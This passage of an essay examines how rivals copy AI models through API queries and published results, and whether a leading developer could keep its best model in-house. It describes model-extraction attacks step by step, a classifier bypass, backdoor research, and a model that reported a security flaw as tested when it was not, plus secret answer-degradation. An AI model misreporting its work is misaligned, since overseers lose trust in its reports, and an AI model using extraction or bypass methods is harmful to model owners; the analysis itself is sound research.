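Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that some commercial models were as easy to copy as the delivery company's prices. Amazon and a company called BigML let customers train models and offer them to others through an API. Many of these were logistic regressions, which estimate the probability *p* that the answer to some question is yes:

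ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The API reported *p*, so an attacker could calculate the left side of the equation and only had to solve for a linear function. Again, *n* + 1 queries were enough. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries to copy an Amazon model that recognised handwritten digits, which took 70 seconds.

BigML's models were decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each end point of a tree usually had its own confidence value, so the reported confidence showed which end point an input had reached. The researchers changed one feature of an input at a time to find where its path through the tree switched. They copied one tree with 1,150 queries and another with about 4,000. Reporting only the final label made extraction much slower but didn't reliably prevent it.

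A large language model has no simple formula that an attacker could solve from end to end, but its last layer is linear. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Carlini and colleagues, describes a model as

*f*(*p*) = softmax(**W** · *g*(*p*))

Here *p* is the prompt, and *g* stands for all the earlier layers, which turn the prompt into a list of *h* numbers. The matrix **W** turns these numbers into a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

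A model may have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary but an *h* of only about 1,000. Its 50,000 scores are then all combinations of the same 1,000 numbers, so they can't vary freely. If an attacker collects the scores for several thousand different prompts, standard linear algebra gives the number of independent patterns in them, which is *h*. The same calculation gives **W**, except for a change of coordinates that the attacker can't detect from outside.

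OpenAI's API reported only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to the score of any token. The attackers gave a large bonus to a few unlikely tokens at a time, read off their probabilities, and subtracted the bonus. In a slower version that needed no probabilities, they raised a token's bonus until the model chose it, which showed how far its original score was below the top token's.

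Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models, and found that *h* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. They also found *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo but didn't publish it, and estimated that recovering the model's whole last layer would cost under $2,000. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and estimated that *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo was about 4,096.

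OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. OpenAI stopped the customer's bonuses from affecting the probabilities it reported, which blocked the cheapest attack. Companies can also limit how often a customer uses bonuses, or add a little noise to the probabilities.

The last layer is of little use on its own. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, *h* is 12,288 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so **W** contains about 618 million of the model's 175 billion parameters, or 0.35 percent. An attacker who recovered **W** would learn something about the model's size but couldn't run the model. Distillation gives a rival far more capability, even though it recovers none of the parameters.

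### Have the discoveries of 2026 weakened the theory?

The claim that some functions are impossible to learn from their answers depends on certain problems being hard, which nobody has proved. AI models made several discoveries about such problems in 2026.

In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, and held that solving it must take time that grows exponentially with *n*. The new algorithm takes time

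2^*O*(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

which eventually grows more slowly than any true exponential. The improvement is tiny, however. Leaving out the unknown constant and using base-2 logarithms, the fraction log log *n* / √log *n* is about 1.02 for 10,000 variables, so the algorithm saves nothing. Even for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, the fraction is still 0.66.

An attacker could write the search for a cipher's key as such a puzzle, but the puzzle would need thousands of variables for the cipher's intermediate steps, so trying all 2¹²⁸ keys would be much quicker. The theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the algorithm doesn't speed up every problem whose solutions are easy to check. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that relied on the refuted hypothesis still hold in slightly weaker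 form under an older hypothesis from 1990, which still seems plausible.

The discoveries about lattices are more relevant because Qian's proof relies on lattice problems. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on *structured* lattices, whose extra regularities make encryption more efficient. The algorithm's running time grows roughly like *n*^(log *n*), much more slowly than an exponential. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack would still need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against even the smallest version of the current encryption standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also concludes that the algorithm doesn't break lattice cryptography.

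Qian's proof uses general lattices, which Anthropic's algorithm doesn't attack. An earlier proof, by Arunachalam, Grilo and Sundaram in 2021, relies on a less secure assumption. It shows that some shallow circuits resist quantum learners, even ones that can choose their questions, if a structured lattice problem is hard. CIRG lists some versions of that problem among those the new algorithm attacks.

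Other researchers have found faster attacks that run on ordinary computers. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives one for some unstructured versions of learning with errors. Its running time is about 2^(*n*/ln ln *n*), where ln ln *n* is only 1.9 for *n* = 1,000. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) had ChatGPT work out how the 3-SAT algorithm could attack structured versions, but the attack would be useful only for astronomically large problems. These attacks are faster than an exponential search but far slower than the efficient learners that the hardness proofs rule out.

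Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This is the most worrying discovery, and outsiders can't check it. The companies did not name the affected systems, but they urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which they said doesn't have the same weaknesses. Post-quantum cryptography mainly replaces RSA and elliptic-curve systems, so the weaknesses are probably in those.

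Large quantum computers, if built, could undermine the original argument of Kearns and Valiant, which relies on RSA and similar systems, and perhaps the 2021 obfuscation method, which uses elliptic curves. Hardness results that use lattices would survive, and pseudorandom functions in general would too, since the 1986 construction works with any secure generator.

Goldwasser, one of the inventors of pseudorandom functions, doesn't think the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. She welcomes the new attacks as tests that will lead to stronger systems (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the published results support her view. Those results have changed how much trust some assumptions deserve, but they haven't made any pseudorandom function in common use learnable.

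### Where language models fall

No theorem establishes how much a rival can learn about a language model from its answers. The sample bound is far too loose for a model with billions of weights, and the hardness results concern functions designed to be hard to learn. But there is good reason to think most of what a language model does is learnable. Its developer found the weights by training on examples and scored attempts, so a practical method of learning something very similar must exist. Nobody could find the key of a pseudorandom function by such training. However many answers a rival collects, it still needs enough computing power and a large enough model to use such a method.

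Parts of a model can still be as hard to find by querying as the lock's 40-digit code. A rival won't learn an obscure fact unless it happens to ask for it, and a developer can hide a behaviour on purpose. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a developer can alter a model to respond to a secret signal, while nobody with only query access can efficiently find an input on which the altered and original models differ. Their proof assumes that digital signatures are secure.

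An owner could not protect a model's main abilities this way, because customers have to be able to find and use them. Encrypting the answers so that only the paying customer can read them gives no protection if that customer is the rival.

The owner also can't take back answers it has already given. The small models trained on ChatGPT's conversations in 2023 learned mostly style, but a rival that kept those conversations could use them to train a much better base model today. An owner may therefore underestimate its leakage if it considers only what rivals can learn this year.

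## Secret processes with visible results

A rival can't distil a model without querying it. If a developer runs its best AI only inside its own organisation, outsiders see only the results it releases, such as proofs, medicines or chips. Manufacturers have long worked in a similar way, selling a product to anyone while keeping secret how they make it.

### Porcelain

Portuguese ships began bringing Chinese porcelain to Europe in quantity in the 16th century. Buyers could see that it was white, hard and thin enough to let light through, but no European potter could make it. Chinese potters mixed kaolin, a white clay, with a powdered rock called petuntse and fired the mixture at about 1,300 °C, so that the rock melted and bound the clay together. The finished porcelain looks like neither ingredient, and nobody in Europe yet knew enough chemistry to analyse it.

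Porcelain lets light through, which misled many Europeans into guessing that it was a kind of glass, so they mixed ground glass into their clay. A Medici workshop in Florence made a passable imitation this way in the 1570s and 1580s, and French factories did so a century later. But this "soft-paste" porcelain was weaker than the Chinese kind and often sagged in the kiln.

The first Europeans to make true porcelain worked for Augustus the Strong, the ruler of Saxony. The scientist Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus had spent years melting minerals with large burning lenses. Johann Friedrich Böttger, an alchemist whom Augustus was holding prisoner in the hope of getting gold, joined this work, and they had a successful recipe in 1708. The factory at Meissen opened two years later. Its early porcelain was a functional duplicate of the Chinese kind, with alabaster in place of petuntse. The Saxons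 knew from Chinese porcelain what to aim for, but they had to find the recipe by experiment.

François Xavier d'Entrecolles, a French Jesuit at the Chinese porcelain centre of Jingdezhen, described how porcelain was made there in letters of 1712 and 1722. He had watched the work, questioned converts in the industry, and read Chinese books on it. He also sent samples of the ingredients to France. The French knew roughly what to do for half a century before they found the right clay at home. The royal factory at Sèvres began making true porcelain only around 1770, after a deposit of kaolin turned up near Limoges.

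Meissen lost its own secret much faster. Workers who left for Vienna helped a competing factory there produce porcelain by 1719. The factory needed only a few people who knew the process, whereas Europeans had bought porcelain for some two centuries without learning how to make it.

### What industrial firms say about secrecy

Economists have asked modern firms how well secrecy works. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research executives in 130 American lines of business to rate several ways of protecting a new process or product on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked 1,478 American industrial laboratories what share of their recent innovations each method had protected effectively. They published the answers in *Protecting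 Their Intellectual Assets* (2000).

| Protection | Processes, 1987 study | Products, 1987 study | Processes, 2000 study | Products, 2000 study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.11 | 5.41 | 38% | 53% |
| Patents | 3.52 | 4.33 | 23% | 35% |
| Sales and service | 4.55 | 5.59 | 31% | 43% |

In the first study, secrecy protected processes better than products. Levin and colleagues explain that a firm can keep a process inside its factory but wants customers to see, buy and use its products. The executives also rated reverse engineering as more useful for learning about a rival's products (4.83) than its processes (4.07), and they rated independent research highest for both.

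The two studies differ on products. Secrecy was the least effective protection for them in the first study but almost level with lead time in the second. Cohen and his co-authors thought firms had come to rely on secrecy more since the early 1980s. The questions also differed, and a rating out of seven can't be converted into a share of innovations. Respondents at the laboratories may have been thinking partly of the time before launch, when a firm can keep a product just as secret as a process.

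In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Edwin Mansfield, another economist, found that the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. Rivals learned of a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months on average, so if development took two years, they would often have known about it before anything was on sale.

A rival that knows how a process works may still need years to get it running, which could explain why executives considered secrecy a fairly good protection for processes. In 106 of 129 industries, the median answer in Levin and colleagues' survey was that a rival could duplicate a major unpatented process within three years. The same was true of a major unpatented product in 114 industries. Secrecy therefore seems to have given processes only slightly more time than products.

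An earlier study of 48 new products also found that imitation took substantial work even after the information was out. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators spent on average about 65 percent as much money and 70 percent as much time as the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents didn't reveal.

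All these figures come from ordinary manufacturing, and the surveys record opinions. A delay of a year or two may have given a chemical company in the 1980s only a modest advantage, but in AI it is long enough for several new generations of models.

### When the secret process is an AI

In economists' terms, an AI that a company uses only in-house is a process, and the things it makes or designs are products. How much a rival learns from these products depends on what kind they are.

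A mathematical proof reveals the most, since it has to contain every step needed to check it. Chemists can identify the molecule in a medicine, and Mansfield writes that without patents it would often be cheap and quick to work out a new drug's composition and begin making it. This helps explain why drug companies rated product patents 6.5 out of 7 in the survey by Levin and colleagues, the highest rating among the 18 industries with the most responses. A chip reveals its circuit but little of the know-how needed to make it. Customers can run software and study what it does, but its source code may stay secret.

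Other traders may see the price and quantity of a financial trade, but not the forecast behind it. If they copy a successful trader, they may act after the price has moved. A company that used its AI only for trading could also hide that it had a new kind of AI, though its profits might make competitors curious. Such uses might not earn enough to replace selling the AI.

In-house results are a much poorer basis for distillation than query access. The rival can't choose the questions in any of these cases, and the owner decides which results to release, usually leaving out the failures. A customer with an API account can test a model's weak points and ask a million variations of a useful question, while someone who reads the owner's ten best proofs gets only ten outputs, often without the instructions that produced them.

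### Two proofs from October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published a faster method of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method takes about *n*³ multiplications for two *n*-by-*n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on larger matrices, which can be split repeatedly into four blocks, so doubling *n* multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. This lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81.

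By 2026 mathematicians had lowered it to about 2.37, and OpenAI's method lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, that is about a billion operations, compared with three billion for the previous record and a trillion for the usual method. (The constant factors made earlier record-breaking methods useless in practice.)

*OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the method to an unnamed internal model. People outside OpenAI couldn't use that model, but they could read the company's paper. Rafael Pass then published an independent proof, and on 27 October *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method and gave an explicit algorithm. In less than a month, other specialists were able to teach OpenAI's discovery.

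OpenAI followed it on 24 November with a proof that no method can do better than an exponent of 9/4. The result contradicts a long-standing conjecture that computers could multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

The second paper contained a solution that OpenAI had not noticed. To reach the main result, the model had first proved something about a simpler problem, deciding whether all the items in a list are different. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians recognised that this step answered a question open since the 1970s. The model had shown that the size of a circuit for the problem must grow faster than the length of the list, while earlier proofs for problems of this kind had shown only that it must grow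 in proportion. An owner that publishes its AI's work may therefore give away discoveries it doesn't know it has.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT puzzles spread even faster. OpenAI released it on 26 October, and Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Unlike the original discoverer, they already knew the answer and had a working argument to shorten.

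Anthropic reached the result without OpenAI's paper. It posted its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Because the two companies reached the same result so close together, their models were presumably of similar ability, and neither company was likely to lose a monopoly by publishing.

Publishing tends to speed the spread of ideas. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long ideas take to move between American firms. The most common delay was 3.3 years for published science and 4.8 years for technology. Those delays include the time later researchers took to do and publish their own work, so they aren't directly comparable with the days and weeks of October 2026. But a proof is unusually easy to pass on, because a specialist can check it without a factory.

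In both cases the result spread without the model. Readers of the papers could learn the new algorithms, but not how OpenAI had trained its model, how many attempts had failed, or how much computing power the successful ones had used.

### Published results as training material

Once a result is public, other developers can train on it. A proof is better training material than a bare answer because it contains the steps, although it leaves out the false starts that a reasoning trace includes. Maier reports that a computer can check part of the November proof, so a developer could add that part to its training data without having to trust the author.

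A theorem published without its proof can still be useful to a rival. The rival can use reinforcement learning to train its own model to prove the theorem, with a proof checker scoring the attempts. Good training problems must be hard but solvable, and the theorem's publication shows that this one can be solved.

The amount of text is small, though. At roughly 1,000 tokens a page, OpenAI's 111-page November paper contains about 111,000 tokens. A rival would need about 36,000 papers of that length to match the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. A monopolist that published a few hundred proofs a year would give its rivals excellent examples, but far too few to copy its model's general ability.

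Software could matter more than proofs, because companies release much more of it and other developers can run it to see whether it works. If an in-house AI wrote a large share of the world's public code, rivals would train on its output just by collecting code from the internet. The owner could avoid this by keeping the source code private, as many companies already do, but that would rule out open-source releases.

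### Knowing that something can be done

A rival can also benefit from learning that something is possible, even if it learns nothing about the method. Suppose a research project would cost $100 million and bring in $500 million if it worked. A company that cares only about expected profit should start the project if its chance of success is above 20 percent. If the company puts the chance at 5 percent, it will spend its money elsewhere. If a competitor announces success, the company might raise its estimate to 50 percent and begin at once.

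A hint about the approach saves still more. If there are *k* equally promising approaches and only one of them works, a company that tries them one by one will need on average

(*k* + 1)/2

attempts. That is 10.5 attempts for 20 approaches, but only 2.5 if the announcement lets the company rule out all but four.

Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, and its main recent example is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI said publicly that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better when it had longer to think. Within months, several other developers had built reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations and guesses that OpenAI needed ten times as many for o1. Those figures include the training of the underlying models, so comparing them can't show how much computation DeepSeek saved by knowing what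 to try.

But competitors could also pay to test o1 and may have trained on its answers, so its case doesn't isolate the effect of knowing that reasoning models work. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that effect better. DeepMind demonstrated it in late 2020 and outlined the method in a talk, but did not release the code until the following summer. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months from little public information.

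European potters knew for about two centuries that porcelain could be made, but this helped them little because they lacked the right clay, hot enough kilns and a sound idea of what porcelain was. The developers who followed o1, by contrast, had nearly everything they needed, including strong language models, chips and experience with reinforcement learning. An announcement therefore helps rivals most when they are already close behind.

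An owner that wants to hide what is possible has to give up the results that attract attention. Announcing the solution to a famous problem reveals that a person or a machine can now solve such problems. Outsiders would learn much less from a modest improvement to a company's own factory.

### Does one result help with the next?

A monopolist could argue that this leakage is harmless because one result reveals little about how to produce the next. A rival that reads a proof learns one more theorem, but the monopolist still has the machine that finds them. Even after a long series of published results, the rival would still have to wait for the monopolist to publish more.

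The matrix papers give this argument some support. Specialists had the October method for weeks, and at least two of them understood it well enough to re-prove or reformulate it, yet the proof that 9/4 is the limit again came from OpenAI's model. That is what one would expect if the result had spread without the ability that produced it, though one example can't prove much, especially since few people would have expected an answer so quickly.

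Epoch AI gives further reasons to think that copying an AI breakthrough takes more than reading about it. Even a company that knew the method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. The company would also have to find out which details matter. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Leaders can also copy from their followers.

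The argument is weaker where a single result is valuable by itself. A company whose AI discovers a new drug may earn billions from that one molecule. If a competitor can legally copy the molecule, the company loses that income, even if the competitor cannot discover drugs itself. The company would still have the only AI of its kind, but it would need a patent to protect what the AI had found.

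## Whether a monopolist can keep its best AI to itself

If a developer stops selling access to its best model, rivals can no longer query it, so they cannot distil it or use it in their own research. They can still study the results the developer releases, steal the model's weights or hire the developer's staff. By withholding the model, the developer also gives up the customers who would have paid to use it.

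### The case for keeping it in-house

Researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most expensive workers. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that a model able to do their job could give a company with hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions. The income from selling access to the model might be small compared with the value of that work. They add that if the first company to build very advanced AI could win the whole market, it would make sense for a company pursuing that goal to keep competitors from using its best model.

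A company can use a model to speed up its own research and also sell access to it, so faster research is not by itself a reason to stop selling. It becomes one if customers use chips that the researchers need, or if rivals buy access and speed up their own research just as much.

AI that improves AI does not guarantee a leader a growing lead if everyone can rent it. Suppose the leader's sixth model does much of the work of building its seventh, and the seventh helps build the eighth. If the leader then sells access to the eighth, a follower can use it to help build a ninth without having paid for the sixth or seventh. The follower still needs chips and a strong model of its own to train, so it will probably start behind the leader.

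The effect on research was still modest in mid-2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model that June, reports that the model meaningfully sped up the company's AI progress but fell well short of doubling its pace. The model helped mostly with engineering and less with deciding what to study. METR, an independent evaluator, thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

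The owner can also use the model for work outside AI. In an exercise on crop disease, two-person teams using Mythos 5 spent 16 hours on plans that expert graders thought would otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. Mythos 5's successor was stronger. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release in November and wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

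Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best strategy depends on the competition. A company far ahead of everyone else can sell its model at a high markup. If several companies have equally good models, models become cheap and most of the profit comes from products built with them. A company with a narrow lead, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, might do best to keep its newest model to itself and use it to build software that competitors can't match with older models.

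By this reasoning, which is based only on markups, a monopolist has the least cause to withhold its model because it can charge the most. But it also has the most to lose from leakage, because it has the longest lead. Selling software instead of model access would stop distillation only if the software didn't pass the model's answers to customers. A finished accounting program would meet that condition, but a programming assistant would not, because a rival could collect its answers.

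### What sales bring in

A monopolist that kept its best AI to itself would most obviously lose money for chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

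Investors can replace some of this income for a while. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded in 2024, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, so it presumably means to sell nothing until it has built one. Investors seem unlikely to give such a company $40 billion a year for long.

Customers also find mistakes. Stix and colleagues point out that models sold to the public usually go through more rounds of testing and get feedback from a wider range of people. Employees catch some mistakes too. In one session Anthropic describes, Mythos 5 reported a security flaw as if it had tested for it, and the employee had to ask for proof to learn that it hadn't. But an AI company's staff mostly write software and do research, so they are less likely to notice errors in areas like tax advice or nursing notes.

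A company that holds back its best model may lose the market to competitors. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. If so, Anthropic's restraint didn't keep such chatbots from the public for long, and OpenAI got the early customers. Anthropic later recovered, and by May 2026 it had about $14 million in revenue per employee, compared with $6.5 million at OpenAI.

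Nathan Lambert wrote on Interconnects in early 2026 that no leading developer would risk giving up its API anytime soon. He reasoned that if distillation were an extreme danger, developers would offer their models only through their own products. They still sell API access, which suggests they think they gain more from sales than they lose through distillation.

That judgement may not apply to a monopolist. The makers of high-speed trains agreed to teach Chinese engineers partly because each expected a competitor to do so if it refused. AI companies are in a similar position, since a rival cut off from Claude can turn to GPT or Gemini. If a monopolist refused access, a rival would have no comparable model to query, so refusing would protect the monopolist much more.

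OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejects hoarding on other grounds. Big Technology quotes him calling the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing".

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, on 7 April 2026, but did not put it on general sale. Fortune had already reported the model's existence in March after a data leak, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

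Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic cited cybersecurity, not distillation, as its reason for restricting Claude Mythos. The model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and attackers could have used it to do the same. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare. The choice of partners fits this explanation. Anthropic would have been unlikely to give early access to Google, which develops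 the competing Gemini models, if its main aim had been to protect its lead.

By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, and said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for general release.

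One week later Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company now had more confidence in the safeguards. Anthropic had also confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. A company about to approach investors has a good reason to put its best model on sale, though the timing doesn't prove that money was the deciding factor.

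Anthropic has since released each new version in two forms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) covers the September versions, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the current restricted form.

| Date in 2026 | On general sale | For approved organisations only | Price per million tokens, input/output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | – | Mythos Preview | $25/$125 |
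| June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | $10/$50 |
| September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | $10/$50 (Fable) |
| November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | $8/$40 |

Fable and Mythos share the same model weights. In Fable, smaller AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology, and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 originally answered those instead. In early figures, at least 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus. Anthropic therefore withheld certain dangerous skills while selling nearly all of the general ability that a competitor would want to distil.

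Two of Fable 5's classifiers were aimed at competitors. One was meant to detect distillation attempts, and the other to detect work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. This is a direct defence against followers who would use each model to help build the next.

At first, when Fable 5 detected such work, it gave less effective answers without telling users. Anthropic did this by, for example, altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, objected that this looked more like protecting a competitive position than like safety, and that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. Two days after the release, Anthropic switched to openly passing these requests to Opus. It said it was concerned that other developers might build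 equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. A company that only wanted to keep its lead would install the same filter, so readers can infer little about Anthropic's motive from it.

OpenAI's November results bear on Anthropic's prediction about its competitors. GPT-6 Cyber scored 61 percent on a test of cyberattack skills, compared with 61.7 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and 76.3 percent for Mythos 5.2. The two companies used different tasks, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that at least one competitor came close to Mythos within about seven months, even though Anthropic had never put those skills on general sale.

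### Delays, weaker versions and chosen customers

A company can withhold a model for a limited time. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. If a company holds each model back for *D* months, and a rival needs *k* months to catch up with a model it can query, the rival's lag is

*D* + *k*

unless its own research gets it there sooner. With *D* and *k* both at six months, the lag would be a year. Lambert estimated that Fable 5 came out at least two months after Anthropic had finished training it, and thought a smarter version was already well under way. Anyone distilling Fable 5 was therefore learning from a model that Anthropic was about to replace.

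A monopolist can sell a weaker public version from the start, but how it weakens that version matters. Export T-72M tanks were built with poorer armour, which is what anyone who cut one open found, whereas Fable is the full model behind classifiers, so anyone who gets past them can use all of it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the American government restricted the model in June after Amazon researchers got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration, so this bypass exposed little. It also concedes that no model is likely to be completely immune to such bypasses.

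The safer method is to keep the strongest model in-house as a teacher and sell a smaller student. Lambert writes that leading developers already use unreleased models to generate training data, and that Claude Sonnet was once better than Anthropic's larger public model partly because it had learned from unreleased versions of that larger model. A rival that distils the student cannot query the teacher. But if the student is almost as good as the teacher, the rival still gets most of the teacher's ability, and if the student is much worse, customers may prefer a competitor's model.

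Selling only to chosen customers makes distillers easier to catch. Anthropic can check who its customers are, and by default it keeps their Mythos data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. But those customers may still buy a lot of output. At $125 per million tokens, $100 million would buy 800 billion tokens of output. Divided equally among 50 partners, that would be 16 billion tokens each. DeepSeek used a quarter of that to distil R1 into smaller models, so one dishonest partner could buy enough output to distil Mythos.

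### A toy calculation

Withholding stops distillation but reduces the money available for research. This toy calculation, with invented numbers, compares the two effects.

A leader is 12 months ahead of its rival, and each would normally make one month's progress per month. If the leader sells its model, distillation makes the rival 25 percent faster. If the leader keeps the model in-house, the rival gets no help, but the leader keeps only a share *b* of its research budget. Assume that its speed is proportional to the square root of the budget, so that four times the money buys twice the speed. After *t* months the lead is

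- 12 − 0.25*t* if the leader sells, and
- 12 − (1 − √*b*)*t* if it does not.

| Leader's choice | Leader's speed | Rival's speed | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the model | 1.00 | 1.25 | 6 months |
| In-house, keeps 20% of its budget | 0.45 | 1.00 | None: the rival is a month ahead |
| In-house, keeps 80% of its budget | 0.89 | 1.00 | 9.5 months |
| In-house, keeps its whole budget | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 months |

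Withholding is better if √*b* is above 0.75, that is, if the leader keeps more than 56 percent of its research budget. The answer therefore depends on the assumption about how much of that budget the leader would keep without customers. It may keep more than its lost revenue suggests, because it wouldn't have to buy chips to serve customers.

The result also depends on how much distillation speeds up the rival. If it made the rival 50 percent faster, selling would use up the whole lead in two years, and withholding would be better as long as the leader kept at least a quarter of its budget. Epoch AI guesses that distillation saves several times the computing power, which could imply an even larger effect. A fourfold saving would double the rival's speed under the square-root rule. But such a large effect on overall progress seems unlikely, because the American lead over China grew during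 2025, while the distillation campaigns were under way.

The table also leaves out any gain to the rival when the leader leaves the market. Many of the leader's customers would pay the rival for its weaker model. If that money made the rival 25 percent faster, a leader that kept 80 percent of its budget would be only 3.5 months ahead after two years, and would have done better to keep selling.

### When a state pays

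A state can fund research from taxes, so it can keep a model in-house without losing its research budget. At its latest rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing power, about four percent of an American defence budget of around $1 trillion. The United States has already given up sales in this way by refusing to export the F-22 fighter.

However, AI could become much more expensive than a fighter programme. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year. Another year at that pace would bring it to about $160 billion, and two years to about $640 billion. Few governments could pay that, and a government that did would face pressure to let its own companies use the AI.

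It is difficult for a country to let its own citizens use its best AI while shutting out foreigners. When the American government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, its order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

A state that kept its AI secret would also need to protect the weights from other states. Anthropic thinks a determined and very capable government would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered biological skills of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights. A military agency might guard the weights better than a company does, but a secret model would be a more attractive target.

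### GCHQ's secret invention

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, had a monopoly on public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key by courier or some other safe route. In 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle, because the encryption key could be public.

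Ellis had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973. In his method, the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from the product. In early 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if others are listening to the line.

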